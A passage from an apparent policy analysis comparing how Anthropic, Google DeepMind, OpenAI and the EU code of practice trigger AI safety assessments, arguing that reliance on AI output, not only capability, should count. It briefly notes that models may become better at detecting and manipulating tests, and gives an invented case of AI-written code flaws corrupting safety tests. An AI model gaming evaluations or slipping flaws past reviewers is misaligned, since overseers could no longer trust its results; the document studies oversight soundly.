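In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra replied on 6 November that, on a reading of the policy and METR's report, it already had. Four days later Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

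The most definite consequence of meeting the threshold is outside review; Anthropic does not have to stop training or releasing models. Anthropic classes a model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. This is an improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic published its last report on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

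It isn't entirely clear which model the rule would apply to. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's announcement rested partly on models that don't exist yet. Anthropic could therefore argue that none of its current models qualifies, though it would struggle to defend skipping the review on that basis after telling investors that it had met the threshold. The trust that oversees the company can request a review in any case.

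Two further promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall standard, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies when several companies have similarly capable models and at least one has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic wrote its new policy to address. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one.

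Anthropic has crossed the threshold at which its own policy recommends the strongest evidence, but its firm commitments are mostly to publish more and let outsiders check it. Outside review could indirectly lead to the stronger evidence if reviewers keep asking how much of an assessment AI produced and who verified it, though the policy does not require Anthropic to measure this.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

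Google DeepMind and OpenAI give reliance less weight. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the framework, a model below all these levels is acceptable whatever people use it for. If every clinic in a country stopped reading its own messages and relied on such a model instead, the framework would not require a new assessment.

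Google DeepMind's framework treats high-risk internal deployment separately. The previous version, from September 2025, had already extended safety reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that reach the capability levels for automating machine-learning research. The company thus recognises that a model can be dangerous before any customer has it. But a model must first reach a capability level, so heavy reliance on a less capable one would not trigger a review.

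OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open entirely new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 also uses capability tiers. Neither framework's tiers depend on how closely users check the output. Like Anthropic, OpenAI takes competition into account, and may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

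Ordinary over-reliance is unlikely ever to meet the framework's tests for which risks to track. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be sudden or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the hypothetical triage system is used in 1,000 clinics and makes 100 serious errors a year in each. If careful nurses miss 5% of the errors, 5,000 patients a year are left waiting. If all the clinics stop checking the system's output, 100,000 are. If one in 50 of those patients died, there would be 2,000 deaths a year. That is as many as in some of the disasters OpenAI has in mind, but the deaths would happen gradually, across 1,000 towns and the whole year, and the risk would not be new, because patients have always died when someone missed an urgent message.

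OpenAI does test for one kind of reliance outside that framework. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI judges whether a model's replies in difficult conversations discourage unhealthy dependence. It reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of test cases, compared with 50% for its predecessor.

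This differs from the reliance the clinic needs to measure, because someone may be attached to a chatbot but ignore its advice, or follow its advice without feeling attached. The test also examines the model's replies, not what people do afterwards. Still, it shows that a laboratory can decide that a form of dependence matters, look for it among its users and test every release for it, without waiting for models to reach a new level of capability.

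### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses deployment more than either of those policies does. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a rough stand-in for capability. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU's market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users there.

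That usage threshold measures how many people use the model but not how much they depend on it. The same is true of the scale of deployment, which Mougan and colleagues suggested as a guide to testing.

The code takes more account of reliance once a model is in the class. Developers who sign it have to consider possible sources of risk, including the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the tools and other systems the model can reach. Their tests should reflect how they expect people to use the model. They also have to reconsider their report on its risks if their case for accepting those risks is seriously weakened, which can happen when people's use of the model changes materially. If many hospitals stopped reviewing a model's output, for example, the developer might have to reassess the risks, provided it heard about the change and thought it relevant to a systemic risk.

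The code doesn't require more evidence when oversight falls below a set level. It also mainly covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI, so missed messages at clinics would probably fall under the rules for high-risk systems and medical devices. Signing is voluntary, but the duties that the code helps developers meet are law, so a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

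| Policy | What triggers an assessment | Can use alone trigger one? | Does more reliance require stronger evidence? | Commitment or recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Regular reports, with capability and usage thresholds | Yes, for large-scale, fully autonomous internal research | Indirectly, and most clearly where AI helps to assess risk | Reports are a commitment, the strongest evidence a recommendation |
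| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Critical capability levels | No, though it treats high-risk internal deployment separately | Only for some internal deployment | A voluntary company policy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical capability | No | No, safeguards follow capability | A voluntary company policy that rivals' conduct can relax |
| EU code of practice | Training computation or designation, then regular updates | A material change in use can lead to a new assessment | Oversight and user numbers are part of the analysis, with no set rule | A voluntary way to meet legal duties |

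### What capability triggers do well

Capability triggers suit misuse, the danger that most of these policies were first written to address. When someone uses a model to make a weapon, the harm comes from correct output, so the over-reliance rate, which concerns acting on wrong output, is not relevant. One determined user can be enough to cause the harm, so a developer that waited for evidence of heavy use would wait too long. It needs to know what the model can do before anyone outside has access to it.

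Developers can also measure capability before release, at least in principle, and customers can't change the result by saying they use the model only for advice. To apply a usage threshold, a developer would have to monitor every customer's reliance, which would be expensive and, for private conversations, intrusive.

The case for measurability is weaker for frontier models. Anthropic concedes that its automated-research threshold has been hard to turn into a practical test, and that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. METR needed months of privileged access to produce an estimate of between 1.3 and 3. Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised the one for automated research in April and July and the one for novel weapons in May. These revisions may all have been improvements, but a company has a good deal of freedom when it writes its own threshold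 and decides when it has been reached.

For this reason, Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a laboratory to adjust or ignore a threshold if a model that crosses it seems harmless, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below one. This is somewhat reassuring about the laboratories' judgement, and he thinks they have mostly made good decisions about releases. But it also means that outsiders can't predict what a company will do by reading its policy.

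The more serious limitation is that a better system can lead to more harm if people check it less, as in the clinic's message-first use. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory merges 50,000 AI-written changes to its code each year, and one in 1,000 contains a flaw that would corrupt its safety tests. If reviewers miss a quarter of the 50 flaws, 12 or 13 get through. A better model halves the number of flaws to 25, but the reviewers now trust it and miss 80%, so 20 get through. Under a policy based only on capability, the laboratory might rate the second model as more able and never investigate why its own evidence had become less reliable.

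When a clinic uses an AI system, it makes sense for the developer to assess the system's capability and for the clinic and its regulators to assess how heavily people rely on it. Anthropic's policy leaves ordinary harms to the company's other rules and to the law, which is reasonable as long as someone else checks for those harms.

When a laboratory uses its own AI system, it is both developer and operator, and outsiders can't see how its staff work, so only the laboratory can measure how heavily they rely on the system. It could give "highly relied on" a definite meaning by measuring how often its reviewers miss known flaws in AI-written work and ordering a new safety assessment when that rate exceeds a limit. It could do the same for the AI-written analysis in its risk reports. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as a factor of two is, but METR or another outside reviewer could check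 whether the laboratory had exceeded it.
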